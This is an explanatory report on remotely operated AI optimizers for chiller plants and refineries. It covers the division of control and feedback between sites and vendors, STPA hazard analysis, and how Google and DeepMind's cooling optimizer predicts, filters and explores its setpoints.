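# Process optimizers run by a vendor or from the cloud: who controls them and what each side can see

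## Who runs the optimizer, where it computes and who owns the plant

A process optimizer is software that chooses an industrial plant's operating targets, such as how cold to make the water in a cooling system or how hot to run a furnace. Plants have used such software for decades, mostly on their own computers and under their own engineers. Some now take their targets from a remote optimizer, which is operated by another organization or runs off site, often in a cloud service. In this report, "the site" is the organization that owns or runs the plant, including its operators and engineers, and "the vendor" is the organization that builds, hosts or operates the optimizer. Public evidence is most complete for cooling in data centers and large buildings. Oil refineries also use commercial AI optimizers, but most public information about them comes from the companies that sell them and those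 companies' customers.

### One chiller plant

A chiller plant makes cold water for a building's air conditioning. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual layout. Pumps send chilled water around the building, where it picks up heat from the air and returns warm. A chiller, which is a large refrigeration machine, moves that heat into a separate loop of condenser water, which carries it to an outdoor cooling tower. Bigger plants have several chillers, towers and pumps, partly for capacity and partly to keep cooling the building if one machine fails.

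A setpoint is the target value, such as a temperature or a flow, that an automatic controller tries to hold. Suppose the setpoint for the water leaving a chiller is 42°F (about 5.6°C). The chiller's controller measures the water temperature and drives the compressor harder if the water is too warm or eases it off if the water is too cold. This feedback loop repeats every few seconds without a person or an outside computer. Other loops hold the water flow by changing pump speed, or the condenser water temperature by changing the speed of the tower fans. None of these loops determines whether 42°F is a sensible setpoint.

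In most chiller plants, a fixed set of rules called the sequence of operations determines which machines run and what setpoints they get. Engineers write these rules from experience and basic physics and program them into the building management system (BMS), the building's own automation. The BMS and its refinery counterpart, the distributed control system (DCS), are both local control systems.

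A supervisory optimizer takes over choosing the setpoints and leaves the control loops alone. Unlike fixed rules, it can weigh trade-offs between machines. Running the tower fans harder uses more electricity, but it makes the condenser water colder, so the chillers need less power. Luo and colleagues found that their optimizer sometimes used this trade-off to cut the plant's total consumption when the fixed rules did not. Choosing the number of chillers involves a similar trade-off. In their mild-weather data, two chillers drew more power than one when the building needed about 200 tons of cooling (a ton is roughly 3.5 kilowatts of heat), but less power than one at 800 tons. An engineer can write a rule for one such crossover, but there are many, they depend on weather and load, and they shift as scale and dirt build up in the heat exchangers.

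The supervisory layer can also work slowly. The optimizer in those experiments picked new targets every five minutes and could not switch chillers on and off more than once in two hours. This slow pace is a large part of why remote operation is feasible. A new temperature target that arrives ten seconds late does little harm, while a ten-second delay in a compressor loop could make it swing back and forth around its target.

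Safety trips are separate from the optimizer and the control layer. A trip stops equipment when a measurement crosses a danger limit. A chiller, for example, shuts down if its refrigerant pressure climbs too high, or if the water inside it comes close to freezing, because ice can burst the tubes. Engineers keep trips separate because the control layer can itself fail. If a faulty temperature sensor leads the controller to overcool the water, a trip that relies on the same sensor will not stop the chiller. Refineries usually separate the two most fully, giving the safety system its own sensors, processors and valves. On a chiller, the separate part may be only a pressure switch in the compressor's stop circuit.

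Trips limit the damage that a bad setpoint can do, but a poor target can waste energy, wear out machines or leave a server hall too warm long before any trip fires. When a trip does fire, the plant loses cooling.

### Three questions inside "cloud control"

In practice, different parties can operate the optimizer, own the computers it runs on, and own the plant. The phrase "cloud AI control" does not specify who fills each role.

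Google's data centers are the simplest case because the same company ran the optimizer and owned the plant. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, announced that a cloud-based system was directly controlling the cooling at several of them. Google and its AI laboratory, DeepMind, later ran a similar optimizer on two plants that belonged to others, one at a university and one in a commercial building, through a BMS from the equipment maker Trane. Imubit, which sells AI optimizers to refineries, trains its models in its own cloud but runs them on the refinery's premises, where they choose the setpoints.

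Where the optimizer computes determines whether a broken internet link stops the flow of setpoints. The operator's staff can change the optimizer day to day. If something goes wrong, the plant's owner has to deal with the consequences, such as a damaged compressor or angry tenants.

The arrangements also differ in what the software may write to the plant. In closed loop, setpoints take effect without a person approving each one. In advisory mode, the optimizer makes recommendations and a person decides whether to apply them. Some products cannot write to the plant at all.

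| Arrangement | Example | Who operates the optimizer | Where it computes | Who owns the plant | What it may write |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One company's cloud controls its own plant | Google's data centers | Google | Google's cloud | Google | Setpoints, in closed loop |
| A vendor's cloud controls a customer's plant through an equipment maker | DeepMind, Google and Trane | DeepMind and Google, with Trane | The vendor's cloud | A university; the owner of a commercial building | Setpoints, in closed loop, through Trane's BMS |
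| A vendor trains the model in its cloud and the model runs on site | Imubit | Imubit supplies and trains the model; the refinery runs the plant around it | Training in the cloud, execution on site | Refinery companies | Setpoints, in closed loop |
| A vendor's product only reads data | Phaidra's Prism at Aligned, October 2026 | Phaidra supplies it; Aligned's operators use it | Not public | Aligned | Nothing |
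| A vendor sells a self-contained platform | Honeywell Forge Cognition, October 2026 | Building operators choose the mode; Honeywell decides which modes are open | Nvidia and Dell hardware; whose premises is not public | Customers, among them Nvidia | Built to act on building systems; for now it advises |

### Reading, advising and writing

The two most recent products in the table need a closer look, because their labels are easy to over-read.

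Phaidra is a Seattle company whose founders include two former DeepMind engineers, one of whom, Jim Gao, co-wrote Google's 2018 announcement. *Alums From Google's DeepMind Want to Bring AI Energy Controls* (Bloomberg News, 2022) described Phaidra's pitch at the time as algorithms that run whole control systems without people adjusting the dials. Phaidra's Prism, which Aligned Data Centers is deploying across its sites, does less. *Phaidra partners Aligned on AI data centre operations* (Salivio, 2026) calls it a "read-only intelligence layer". It takes in operating documents and data from building management and electrical monitoring systems, then flags early irregularities, helps staff trace faults to their causes, and answers their questions in ordinary language. Prism affects the equipment only when an operator acts on its guidance.

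Read-only access can be a stronger restriction than advisory mode. An optimizer in advisory mode may well have a path for writing setpoints that someone has switched off and could switch back on. A one-way data connection has no such path. Salivio gives no detail on how the companies enforce "read-only" at Aligned, so it could mean either a disabled write path or a one-way connection.

Honeywell's Forge Cognition is harder to classify. Climate Control News' *AI platform for facility operations* (2026) describes it as a "self-contained" platform that combines AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks) with digital twins (simulations of the building updated with live data). Customers can run it in manual, semi-autonomous or autonomous mode, and operators can override it at any time. This description implies that the platform sends commands to the building's systems.

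Honeywell's chief technology officer, Suresh Venkatarayalu, gave a narrower account in an interview with Lichtenberg (2026), *Honeywell Technologies launches a 'brain behind the building' with Nvidia and Dell*: "We have not opened up an autonomy right now." He expects people to stay in the loop for probably two to three years, after which customers will choose when to switch. The interview is the better guide to what is available now, because it describes what Honeywell has enabled rather than what the design permits. Unlike the list of modes, it also shows that the vendor decides which modes the operator can choose from.

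In the pilot at Voyager, Nvidia's headquarters building in California, the software only advises, so somebody still has to change how the building runs. Venkatarayalu says the software found that heating in many zones followed a standard of about 58 degrees all year, whatever the weather. Honeywell estimates that Voyager could save close to 10% of its energy, but Lichtenberg notes that nobody has achieved that saving yet.

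The evidence does not establish that Forge Cognition runs on the customer's site, although "self-contained" suggests it. Honeywell's Chinese-language release, published by e-works as *霍尼韦尔科技携手英伟达、戴尔科技推出Forge Cognition，推动物理AI在建筑及工业运营领域的应用*, uses a word closer to "integrated". The release lists Nvidia processors and Dell servers, and in it Honeywell promises deployment from the data center to the edge, meaning computers at or near the equipment. It does not state whose data center, or who administers the machines. Honeywell's wider set of Forge tools combines small language models at the edge with larger applications in the cloud, according to Control Global's *Honeywell's AI tools ease the move from automation to autonomy*. A buyer who needs to know where Forge Cognition computes would have to get the answer in writing.

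Trane now sells its own cloud service, Trane Autonomous Control, which adjusts heating and cooling across a customer's buildings through Trane's controllers. The same company therefore runs the optimizer and makes the local controls that receive its setpoints. Trane advertises savings of up to 25% of the energy for heating and cooling, with "no human interaction needed". Honeywell is moving the same way in process plants. Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition for Borouge International* describes a control system platform that makes both recommendations and automated decisions, which Honeywell demonstrated live at Borouge's Ruwais facility in Abu Dhabi. When one supplier provides both layers, the site has one fewer independent party that might catch a bad target. A site's operator can also help develop the optimizer. Telecompaper's *NTT Data, Daikin begin AI cooling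 optimisation trial for data centres* reports that NTT Data, which runs data centers, and Daikin, which makes cooling equipment, are developing one together.

### Why a site lets an outsider choose its targets

A plant owner lets a vendor run the optimizer mostly because it lacks the people to do the job itself. Honeywell's chief executive, Vimal Kapur, argues that staff in data centers and refineries can no longer keep up with the exceptions their automation produces (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Honeywell Technologies CEO says 50 years of automation have gotten too complex*). Kapur is selling a remedy, but Jon Van Wyck of the consultancy BCG, who was not, told Bloomberg News in 2022 that manufacturers able to try such a system and maintain it were "very few and far between". Luo and colleagues also concluded that no off-the-shelf algorithm would work without major changes, and their own project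 needed machine-learning researchers and cooling engineers from three organizations. The price can be attractive as well. Gao told Bloomberg News that Phaidra's customers pay less than they save on energy.

Vendors also point to the data they pool across plants. Honeywell counts more than 324,000 connected sites and promises that each new connection makes the platform "smarter for every customer on it". This is plausible for spotting faults, since a failing pump in Dubai probably resembles one in Singapore. The case is weaker for choosing setpoints. Luo and colleagues had to learn from each building's own data, and they discarded records from the old fixed rules because the settings had varied too little for the model to learn much. A checklist of data problems from the first building helped at the second, but transferring a trained model between buildings was still future work. Pooling may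 have improved since that work in 2022, but the evidence that it helps choose setpoints is still largely vendors' word.

Continuing support is the strongest of the reasons. A model that fits a plant in spring may fit it badly by autumn, because sensors drift, equipment fouls, and cleaning a heat exchanger can suddenly raise a chiller's efficiency. Luo and colleagues retrained their model every day and kept working with Trane and the building managers on faulty data and conflicting limits. Without this upkeep, an optimizer would soon perform poorly. The site therefore buys a service, and the vendor keeps changing the software that sets targets for the site's equipment.

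Whether the computer is in the cloud therefore matters less than who may change the optimizer, including its model and the limits it works within, and whether the site can see and veto what the optimizer does.

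## Mapping commands and feedback across two organizations

To judge how much control it has over a remote optimizer, a site needs to know who can command what and what information each party gets back. One way to work this out is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a hazard analysis method that grew out of Nancy Leveson's work at MIT. STPA covers the failure of individual parts, which older methods mostly focus on, and also the harm that parts might do together even when each works correctly.

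The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives an example from the car ferries of Washington State. A local rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved while its engine was off, as cars on a ferry do. When the boats reached port, the rental cars could not drive off, and the ferry system stopped until enough tow trucks arrived. The problem came from how the two organizations' equipment interacted, although nothing on the cars or the boats had failed. Neither organization had much reason to study the other's equipment.

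### Controllers and their pictures of the plant

STPA describes a system as a set of control loops. In each loop, a controller, which can be a person, a program or an organization, sends control actions to a process and receives feedback from it. The controller chooses its actions using a decision rule and a process model, which is its picture of the process's current state. If that picture is wrong, for example because a faulty sensor gives a chiller's controller bad readings, a controller that is working correctly can still give a harmful command.

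An analyst joins these loops into a control structure, a diagram with the highest authority at the top, commands running down and feedback running up. The diagram shows functions rather than wiring, so the analyst can at first draw a single arrow for a setpoint that crosses a cloud service, an internet gateway and a building network. An arrow means only that a channel exists. The command may get lost, or the receiver may reject it, as a local control system should when a setpoint is dangerous.

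The analysis begins with losses, such as ruined servers or a wrecked compressor, and then hazards, which are states of the whole system that would lead to a loss in the worst conditions. A server hall getting less cooling than it needs is a hazard. On a quiet night it may do no harm for hours, which gives people time to act if they know about it.

With the hazards listed and the control structure drawn, the analyst takes each control action and asks when it would be unsafe. Leveson and Thomas allow four ways and call the list provably complete. For a chilled-water setpoint they might look like this:

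- The optimizer sends no colder target when the cooling load rises.
- It sends a target that is too warm for the load.
- It sends the right target too late, or shuts down one chiller before the next is running.
- A target stays in force too long, as when the BMS holds last night's value into a hot afternoon.

The next step is to look for causes, which Thomas, Klein and Holthaus (2026), in *STPA Hazard Analysis Practice*, sort by where the control loop goes wrong. The controller may make a bad decision despite good feedback, or the feedback may misrepresent the process. The command may never reach the process, or the process may receive it and not respond as it should.

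In the cooling trials by Luo and colleagues, the sensor inside a chiller in some cases read 2°F higher than the sensor on the shared supply pipe. The optimizer learned to compensate. To get 45°F water in the pipe, the warmest its limits allowed, it gave the chiller a setpoint of 47°F. If a technician then correctly recalibrated the chiller's sensor but nobody told the vendor, the same setpoint would produce 47°F water, two degrees over the limit, even though no equipment had malfunctioned. This would last until the optimizer adjusted or a limit check removed it from control. Luo and colleagues report no such incident, but they did record a recalibration that made the chiller readings jump.

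### The control structure of a vendor-run chiller plant

Those trials also provide most of an example control structure. The chillers, pumps and cooling towers are at the bottom, and the BMS commands them. The cloud optimizer is above the BMS. Every five minutes, it took in 50 of the 176 available measurements and returned 12 settings for temperatures, flows, a pressure and the number of machines to run. The vendor's engineers are above the optimizer because they write its software and enter its limits.

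The equipment maker, Trane in these trials, belongs to neither the site nor the optimizer's vendor, but it programs the BMS and so determines how an incoming setpoint turns into commands to machines. The site's operators can also command the BMS, so they and the optimizer both control the same equipment. The site's engineers decide what limits the plant must respect, and its management signs the contract. Luo and colleagues discuss facility managers but not contracts or senior management, so the table's top row describes what such an arrangement would ordinarily need.

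| Controller | What it commands | What feedback it gets | What it must assume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site management | The vendor, through the contract; its own staff, through budgets and priorities | Savings reports, bills, news of serious incidents | Somebody checks the optimizer from day to day |
| Site engineers | Operating limits, maintenance, calibration | Trends in plant data, reports from operators and the vendor | The limits in the optimizer are the limits they meant |
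| Site operators | The BMS and, through it, the equipment | BMS screens, alarms, complaints about heat | An odd setpoint has a good reason behind it |
| Vendor engineers | The optimizer's model, limits and software | Plant data, the optimizer's logs, calls from the site | Nobody has altered the plant without telling them |
| Cloud optimizer | Setpoints and the number of machines running | Sensor readings every five minutes | The sensors read as they did in training, and the BMS applied the last setpoints |
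| Equipment maker | The BMS program | BMS faults, requests from the site and the vendor | A change to the program will not upset the optimizer |
| Local control system | Chillers, pumps, fans | Temperatures, flows, machine status | Its sensors are right, and a setpoint within its limits suits the conditions |

Several of these assumptions did not fully hold in the trials. The facility managers could judge whether a situation was acceptable, but they had never needed to write their limits as mathematics. Luo and colleagues ended up with 59 limits on the settings and 24 on the resulting measurements. Some limits conflicted, which at times left the optimizer with no permitted action. Some sensors used different units from the limits. The program that turned the optimizer's choices into machine commands also changed several times, so from the optimizer's side the plant behaved differently even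 though no one had changed the chillers.

It is also risky to assume that the BMS applied the last setpoints, because the BMS in these trials could modify a setting before passing it on. Leveson and Thomas describe it as a common flaw for a controller to assume, without feedback, that its earlier commands took effect.

Klein, Holthaus and Barroso (2025), in *STPA for Software Systems*, found the same flaw in a Google Maps design. The software received lists of closed roads from an outside supplier, compared each new list with the previous one, and sent only the differences to the map. If an update failed to reach the map, the next comparison showed no difference, so the software never resent the update and the map kept showing the closed road as open. Each component worked as its designers intended, but the design lacked feedback from the live map. A cooling optimizer likewise needs feedback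 on the setpoint actually in force, and an acknowledgement that the BMS received a message is not enough.

### The contract and the support line

Many of the arrows between the two organizations represent written or spoken communication instead of sensor data. Leveson and Thomas count indirect influence as control when someone uses it to reach a goal, as when managers assign priorities or an airline issues procedures to its pilots. By this standard, the contract is a control action from site management to the vendor. It specifies what the vendor should aim for and avoid, and it may stay unchanged for years. Site management gets the matching feedback through periodic reports and invoices.

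A support line is harder to classify as command or feedback. An operator who calls the vendor about a strange setpoint will probably get a response, but that doesn't give the operator authority over the vendor. The handbook illustrates the difference with a pilot who declares an emergency. Air traffic control has to react, but the pilot has not taken command of it. A support call is likewise feedback, because the vendor decides what to do about it. It becomes a command only if the contract obliges the vendor to act on it, for instance by withdrawing the optimizer when the site asks. The label hardly matters for the analysis, since Leveson and Thomas expect later steps to catch the same problems either way, but it matters a good deal to the site, which has less authority than it thinks if it mistakes its support line for a control channel.

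Support requests are also slow compared with the optimizer. An optimizer that acts every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day, so if a request takes three days, the plant receives 864 more sets of targets before the vendor changes anything. The support line can correct a recurring fault in the optimizer, but the site needs a fast control of its own to stop a problem that develops within hours.

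Slow feedback can still change how a system works. Google's data center operators used an earlier optimizer in advisory mode for a time and told its developers that carrying out the advice by hand took too much effort and supervision. Gamble and Gao credit these comments with the move to direct control. But the operators and developers worked for the same corporate group. A customer's operators would have had to raise the same complaint through an account manager or at contract renewal.

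### Gaps and overlaps

Within one organization, fixing a missing feedback path is mostly engineering work, such as adding a sensor or an alarm. Between two organizations, it also takes negotiation. The vendor may need the site's permission to read maintenance records, and the site may need the vendor's permission to read the optimizer's logs.

Drawing on the accident researcher Leplat, Leveson (2012) writes in *Engineering a Safer World* that the danger is greatest in overlap areas, where two controllers act on the same process, and in boundary areas, where separately controlled processes meet. One study of the steel industry found that 67% of technical incidents with material damage occurred in areas where groups worked together, although such areas made up only a small share of the total. This evidence is old and comes from a different kind of plant, but the examples behind it are easy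 to recognize. At one iron and steel works, a signal that told transport workers the state of the blast furnace stayed broken because the furnace and transport departments each waited for the other to fix it.

Faverge, another researcher Leveson cites, linked such trouble to the number of management levels between the workers and their nearest common manager. A site and its vendor have no common manager. The closest substitute is their contract, which few operators will have read.

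In a chiller plant, the chilled-water setpoint is an overlap area, because both the optimizer and the operators can change it. Two competent controllers can still give conflicting commands there. In 2002, two aircraft collided over southern Germany after the onboard collision-avoidance system and the ground controller gave conflicting instructions. Either set of instructions would have kept the aircraft apart if both crews had followed it, but one crew followed the onboard system and the other followed the ground controller.

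The connection between the chiller plant and the building's air handlers is a boundary area. If rooms get too warm, the cause may be the water temperature or the fans. A vendor that controls only the water can reasonably suspect the fans, while the site's staff suspect the optimizer.

When two organizations share the work of monitoring, each may assume the other is doing it. Before the launch that lost a Milstar satellite, nobody had tested the flight software with the settings file the rocket would use, which contained errors. Each group had assumed that another was doing that test. Klein and colleagues teach with a similar scenario in which two software teams share on-call duty and each expects the other to handle the alerts. This mistake is easy to make with a remote optimizer. The vendor's engineers may expect the operators to notice trouble because they are next to the equipment, while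 the operators may expect the vendor to notice because it understands the model.

Leveson and Thomas point out that a single chain of command makes clear who is responsible but reacts more slowly and depends on every intermediate link. Parallel controllers can each stop a dangerous operation without asking anyone, but this arrangement is prone to confusion about who is responsible. A site can combine the two patterns by letting any party stop the optimizer while making one named party responsible for watching it.

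### Google's quota adjuster

Google's computing infrastructure provides a well-documented case of a safeguard that nobody was monitoring. The case involved software within one company, with no vendor, contract or physical plant, so it applies to remote optimizers only by analogy.

Google assigns its internal software services quotas of computing resources. An automatic program, the quota rightsizer, monitors each service's usage and lowers the quota of any service that consistently uses less than its share. According to Falzone and Sloss's USENIX article *The Evolution of SRE at Google* (2024), the rightsizer received incorrect usage figures for a critical service in 2021 and calculated a new quota far below what the service was using. The system delayed the cut for several weeks so that someone could step in if the number was wrong, but nobody was told the cut was pending. When it took effect,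 it caused a significant outage.

An analyst using STPA would have started from the command to reduce a quota and asked when it is unsafe, for example when the new quota falls below what the service needs. The analyst would then have asked how that could happen. The rightsizer might calculate wrongly from good data, or it might get wrong usage figures, or none. Its command might not reach the quota system, or the quota system might mishandle it.

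Asking about the usage figures reveals the flaw. The figures came from several data collectors and some tricky aggregation, and if the result was too low, the rightsizer would cut the quota as designed. Engineers had given the adjustment algorithm a lot of attention but understood its input figures less well.

A second loop, from the rightsizer up to the engineers, was also broken. Falzone and Sloss quote four conditions for control from the cybernetics pioneer W. R. Ashby: a controller needs a goal, a way to act, a model of the system and a way to observe its state. The engineers had a goal and weeks to act, but they could not see that there was a problem.

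Holthaus, in *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google*, describes what looks like the same outage, with a delay of 30 days, but adds that indicators of the coming change existed and no engineer was monitoring them. The two accounts differ on whether the warning was missing or unread. In a vendor-run plant, a missing warning would call for a new channel, while an unread one would call for someone assigned to read it. A vendor's two-week delay of a model update protects the site only if someone there gets the notice, understands it and can object.

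Falzone and Sloss present the analysis and the outage together, so the case illustrates STPA but doesn't test whether it can predict failures. The road-closure project is better evidence because the team analyzed an approved design that was ready to ship. Thomas and colleagues report that finding seven critical flaws took 26 hours of engineers' time, and that fixing them prevented a major outage. Google's engineers advocate the method, and the count comes from one project, but 26 hours of work is small compared with the losses from a plant shutdown.

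Drawing on Google's experience, Holthaus writes that most software developers design the commands thoughtfully but spend "less time (if any!)" on the feedback. When Google's STPA specialists drew one system's control structure with only four boxes, they saw at once that one controller lacked information it needed from another. The claim about developers is a practitioner's impression, not a survey finding. A plausible reason for the neglect is that a missing command path stops the system from working, so someone notices on the first day, while a missing report goes unnoticed until something else goes wrong. Leveson makes the stricter claim that no control system performs better than its measuring channel.

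### What the diagram leaves open

This analysis does not estimate how likely a fault is. STPA is designed to consider the worst case, so an unsafe command stays on the list even when a safeguard exists, since the safeguard may also fail. Leveson and Thomas argue that nobody can know the probability of a hazard in a system that relies heavily on software, even after detailed design. They have also seen people on real projects dismiss reasonable scenarios as extremely unlikely.

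That is a good argument against made-up probabilities, but the site still has a long list of scenarios and a limited budget. It can rank the scenarios by the severity of the loss. To estimate frequency, it needs operating records, such as logs of optimizer dropouts and of setpoints the BMS altered. Some of those records may belong to the vendor.

Each organization's access to information limits what it can include in the diagram. Leveson and Thomas advise drawing the system's boundary around the parts that its designers have some control over. A site's boundary may end where the data leaves for the cloud, and the vendor's may end at the BMS. Each organization could carefully analyze its own half and still miss a problem like the recalibrated sensor, because finding it requires facts from both.

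Drawing a useful control structure also takes practice. Holthaus found that two days of training gave Google's engineers a solid start but didn't make them skilled, and that choosing the right level of detail was a major challenge. Sites that hired a vendor because they had too few specialists will probably need outside help, preferably not only from the vendor.

Mapping is also harder when controllers change roles. In *System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers*, an MIT thesis supervised by Leveson, Kopeikin argues that existing methods have trouble with systems whose controllers shift authority among themselves and help close one another's loops. In a chiller plant, authority shifts whenever control passes between the optimizer and the site's own rules. A single diagram can show both as sources of commands to the BMS, but not which one is in control at a given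 moment, so the analyst has to examine each mode separately, and the handover between them.

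## How a setpoint is computed remotely and sent to the plant

The cloud optimizer recalculates setpoints every few minutes and sends them to the local control system, which a control structure shows as a single arrow. The details of the calculation determine which mistakes can reach the plant, and whether the optimizer only applies what it has already learned or keeps running small experiments on the site's equipment.

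### Google's data centers, 2016 to 2018

Google began applying machine learning to its data centers in about 2014. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) described a system that recommended cooling settings to the operators. The system's developers trained an ensemble, a group of neural networks that each make the same prediction separately, on data that thousands of sensors had already collected, such as temperatures, pump speeds and setpoints. The ensemble predicted the data center's power usage effectiveness (PUE), the building's total energy use divided by the energy its computers use. Two more ensembles predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, to check that a recommendation would not push the data center past its operating limits.

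The developers tested the system on a live data center by switching its recommendations on and off. Evans and Gao report that cooling used 40% less energy with the recommendations on. Cooling is only part of a data center's overhead, so the PUE overhead, the part of PUE above 1.0, fell by 15%. That reduction would lower a PUE of 1.12 to about 1.10. The published graph covers one typical day of testing, which is too short to show how the saving varies with the weather.

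In 2018, Google removed the manual step that its operators had found so laborious. Gamble and Gao's announcement describes a cycle with four steps:

1. Every five minutes, the cloud service takes a snapshot of the cooling system from thousands of sensors.
2. Neural networks predict how different combinations of settings would affect energy use and temperature.
3. The software discards combinations that would break the operators' safety limits, along with any it has little confidence in, and picks the one with the lowest predicted energy use from the rest.
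4. It sends that combination to the data center, where the local control system checks it before applying it.

Gamble and Gao say there are billions of possible combinations. The developers kept the optimizer within a narrower operating range than the equipment allowed, giving up some savings for reliability.

When direct control began, the data centers used 12% less energy per unit of cooling than they had before AI control. Nine months later, the improvement was about 30%. Gamble and Gao attribute the gain to more training data, which grew from roughly 12 million examples to more than 80 million over the same period.

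The two curves rose together, but weather, computing load or new equipment could explain part of the gain, because Google compared the data centers with their own past and not with a similar plant running under the old rules at the same time. The nine months included a winter, and one operator, Dan Fuenffinger, singled out how the system used winter conditions to make colder water. The graph's twelve-month trailing average would even out the seasons only after a full year of direct control.

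The 30% also doesn't represent a decline from the 40% of 2016, because the 40% came from an on-off test at one data center, while the 30% is an average over several, with tighter limits on what the optimizer could do. Outsiders have had little other evidence. Electronics Cooling's *DCIM and DeepMind Take 2 AI to Control Google's Data Center Cooling* (2018) noted that much of Google's data was still unpublished.

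The fullest public account of the method came in 2022 from the experiments with Trane. Luo and colleagues write that the core algorithm in those experiments is similar to the one in Google's data centers. They call it reinforcement learning, in which software learns from the results of its actions which actions work best. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) does not count Google's data centers as a confirmed case of reinforcement learning unless a public primary source establishes it. Luo and colleagues come close to providing one, since they include DeepMind and Google staff. For a site, whether the optimizer learns by trying things out on the running plant matters more than what the method is called, and the optimizer in the Trane experiments did learn this way.

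### Predicting the next fifteen minutes

The optimizer in those experiments had one minute to turn its 50 sensor readings into 12 settings. The software could fill a short gap in the readings with an earlier value.

At one of the sites, the optimizer sent the plant 12 settings every time. They included a water temperature between 40 and 52°F for each of three chillers, a condenser water flow between 700 and 5,400 gallons a minute, and the numbers of pumps and cooling towers to run. A few settings applied only in weather cold enough to cool the water without running a chiller's compressor. The plant ignored any settings that did not apply.

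The software used ten neural networks to compare possible settings. Each network took the 50 readings and one candidate set of 12 settings and made 25 predictions about the next 15 minutes. One was the plant's average power draw, and the other 24 were the highest or lowest values that measurements with limits would reach. The peak is the right value to predict for an upper limit because water that averages 44°F can still reach 46°F.

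All ten networks had the same design and training data, but each started from different random values and received the data in a different order. The predictions of networks trained this way tend to be further apart when conditions are unlike those in the training data, so the software used the standard deviation of the ten predictions as its estimate of uncertainty.

Each plant produced only about 300 examples a day, and the records from the fixed rules had little variety. Because of that lack of variety, the early models could predict energy use well from weather and load alone, without using the 12 settings. Ordinary accuracy scores didn't reveal this fault, but it made the models useless for control, since they predicted the same energy use whatever the optimizer did.

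The developers found the fault by changing one setting at a time in a model's input and comparing the response with what cooling engineers expected. For example, predicted energy use should go up when a second chiller runs at low load. They turned a few dozen such relationships into automatic tests and made the combined score their main criterion for deploying a new model. They accepted somewhat worse average accuracy to get a model that responded correctly to the settings. A survey of the field, *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), finds that researchers rarely connect prediction accuracy to the energy a plant saves.

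### Choosing among 100,000 candidates

The networks only score settings, so other software proposes them. Even a coarse grid, with four values for each adjustable temperature, flow or pressure, gives about 10 million combinations. Removing those that break a fixed limit on the settings leaves about 100,000, and the software caps the list at that number. Most candidates are close to the current settings, with a few further away in case the plant needs a bigger change.

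Even when the AI was in control, the number of chillers, one of the most consequential choices, was set by rules that engineers wrote from their knowledge of the plant and its past data. The networks chose the other settings. The engineers used rules for the number of chillers because the two-hour limit on switching them gave that choice consequences far beyond a 15-minute prediction.

The software then tested each candidate against the 24 limits on measurements. For an upper limit, it kept a candidate only if

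predicted peak + standard deviation ≤ limit.

In 95% of cycles, it picked the surviving candidate with the lowest value of

predicted energy + standard deviation.

Adding the standard deviation here penalizes settings where the model's predictions are uncertain. This matters in a search over so many candidates because the lowest predicted energy use is often an underestimate.

In the other 5% of cycles, the optimizer explored. It gave each survivor a score of

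standard deviation − predicted energy

and drew one at random, with better odds for higher scores. Uncertainty now counted in a candidate's favor, since trying an unfamiliar setting teaches the model more.

Suppose the water leaving the plant must stay at or below 45°F and only three candidates are left. This example uses invented numbers and gives energy as average power in kilowatts.

| Candidate | Predicted peak temperature | Peak plus margin | Predicted energy | Energy plus margin (lowest wins) | Exploration score (higher is likelier) |
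|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 44.2 ± 0.3°F | 44.5°F, kept | 410 ± 5 | 415 | −405 |
| B | 44.8 ± 0.4°F | 45.2°F, discarded | 395 | – | – |
| C | 44.5 ± 0.2°F | 44.7°F, kept | 400 ± 20 | 420 | −380 |

B would use the least energy, and its predicted temperature is within the limit, but it no longer meets the limit once the software adds the margin. Normally the software chooses A, even though C is predicted to use 10 kilowatts less, because the networks' predictions vary more for C. In an exploring cycle, C ranks first.

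However, the optimizer would choose C only about 56% of the time and A about 44%. The chance of choosing each candidate that passes the filter is proportional to e^(β × score), and Luo and colleagues set β to 0.01. C scores 25 higher than A, so it is e^0.25, or about 1.28, times as likely to be chosen. A candidate that scored 100 lower than C would still have more than a third of C's chance. Luo and colleagues describe exploration as trying an action that looks promising, but if their scores are on a scale like this one, an exploring cycle could choose almost any candidate that passes the filter.

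An optimizer that explores in 5% of its 288 daily cycles runs about 14 deliberate trials a day on the customer's plant. Each trial has to pass the same limits as any other choice, and the next cycle can reverse it five minutes later. The trials are useful because the old rules left such uninformative data. Still, the site bears any extra wear or energy use, and its operators cannot tell a trial from a mistake unless the vendor marks it. Before allowing closed-loop control, a site should ask what the exploration rate is and whether the vendor can set it to zero during a heat wave or while a backup chiller is out of service.

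### How much protection the filter gives

The software can enforce limits on settings more reliably than limits on measurements. It can keep a chiller's setpoint within a range of 40 to 52°F exactly, because it chooses the setpoint, but it can only predict the resulting temperature. Luo and colleagues therefore promise only that the measurement limits will hold if the predictions are right.

The margin of one standard deviation helps, but it measures how much the ten networks disagree, and they can all be wrong in the same way. If they were trained on data from a sensor that reads two degrees low, they may agree closely on a temperature that is two degrees too low. Even if the spread matched the true error and the errors followed a bell curve, a candidate right at the edge of the filter would break its limit about one time in six.

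Reinforcement learning for power systems has the same weakness. Su, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems*, warn that limits that hold in theory may fail in a real system, because simulations differ from reality and demand is uncertain. They add that training on real systems is still fairly rare and happens mainly where the risk is low, as in building energy management. Prediction errors do less harm in a chilled water system because a large building warms up slowly.

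The optimizer sends its chosen settings to the BMS, which runs its own safety checks and accepts the settings only while an operator's switch allows AI control.

### What the live tests with Trane found

Weather affects a chiller plant's energy use so much that a simple before-and-after comparison can mislead. Luo and colleagues therefore alternated daily between the optimizer and Trane's fixed rules at each plant. They excluded the first two hours after each handover, when the plant was still responding to the previous controller. They compared only hours with similar outdoor temperature and cooling load, and weighted the differences by how much time the plant spent in each set of conditions.

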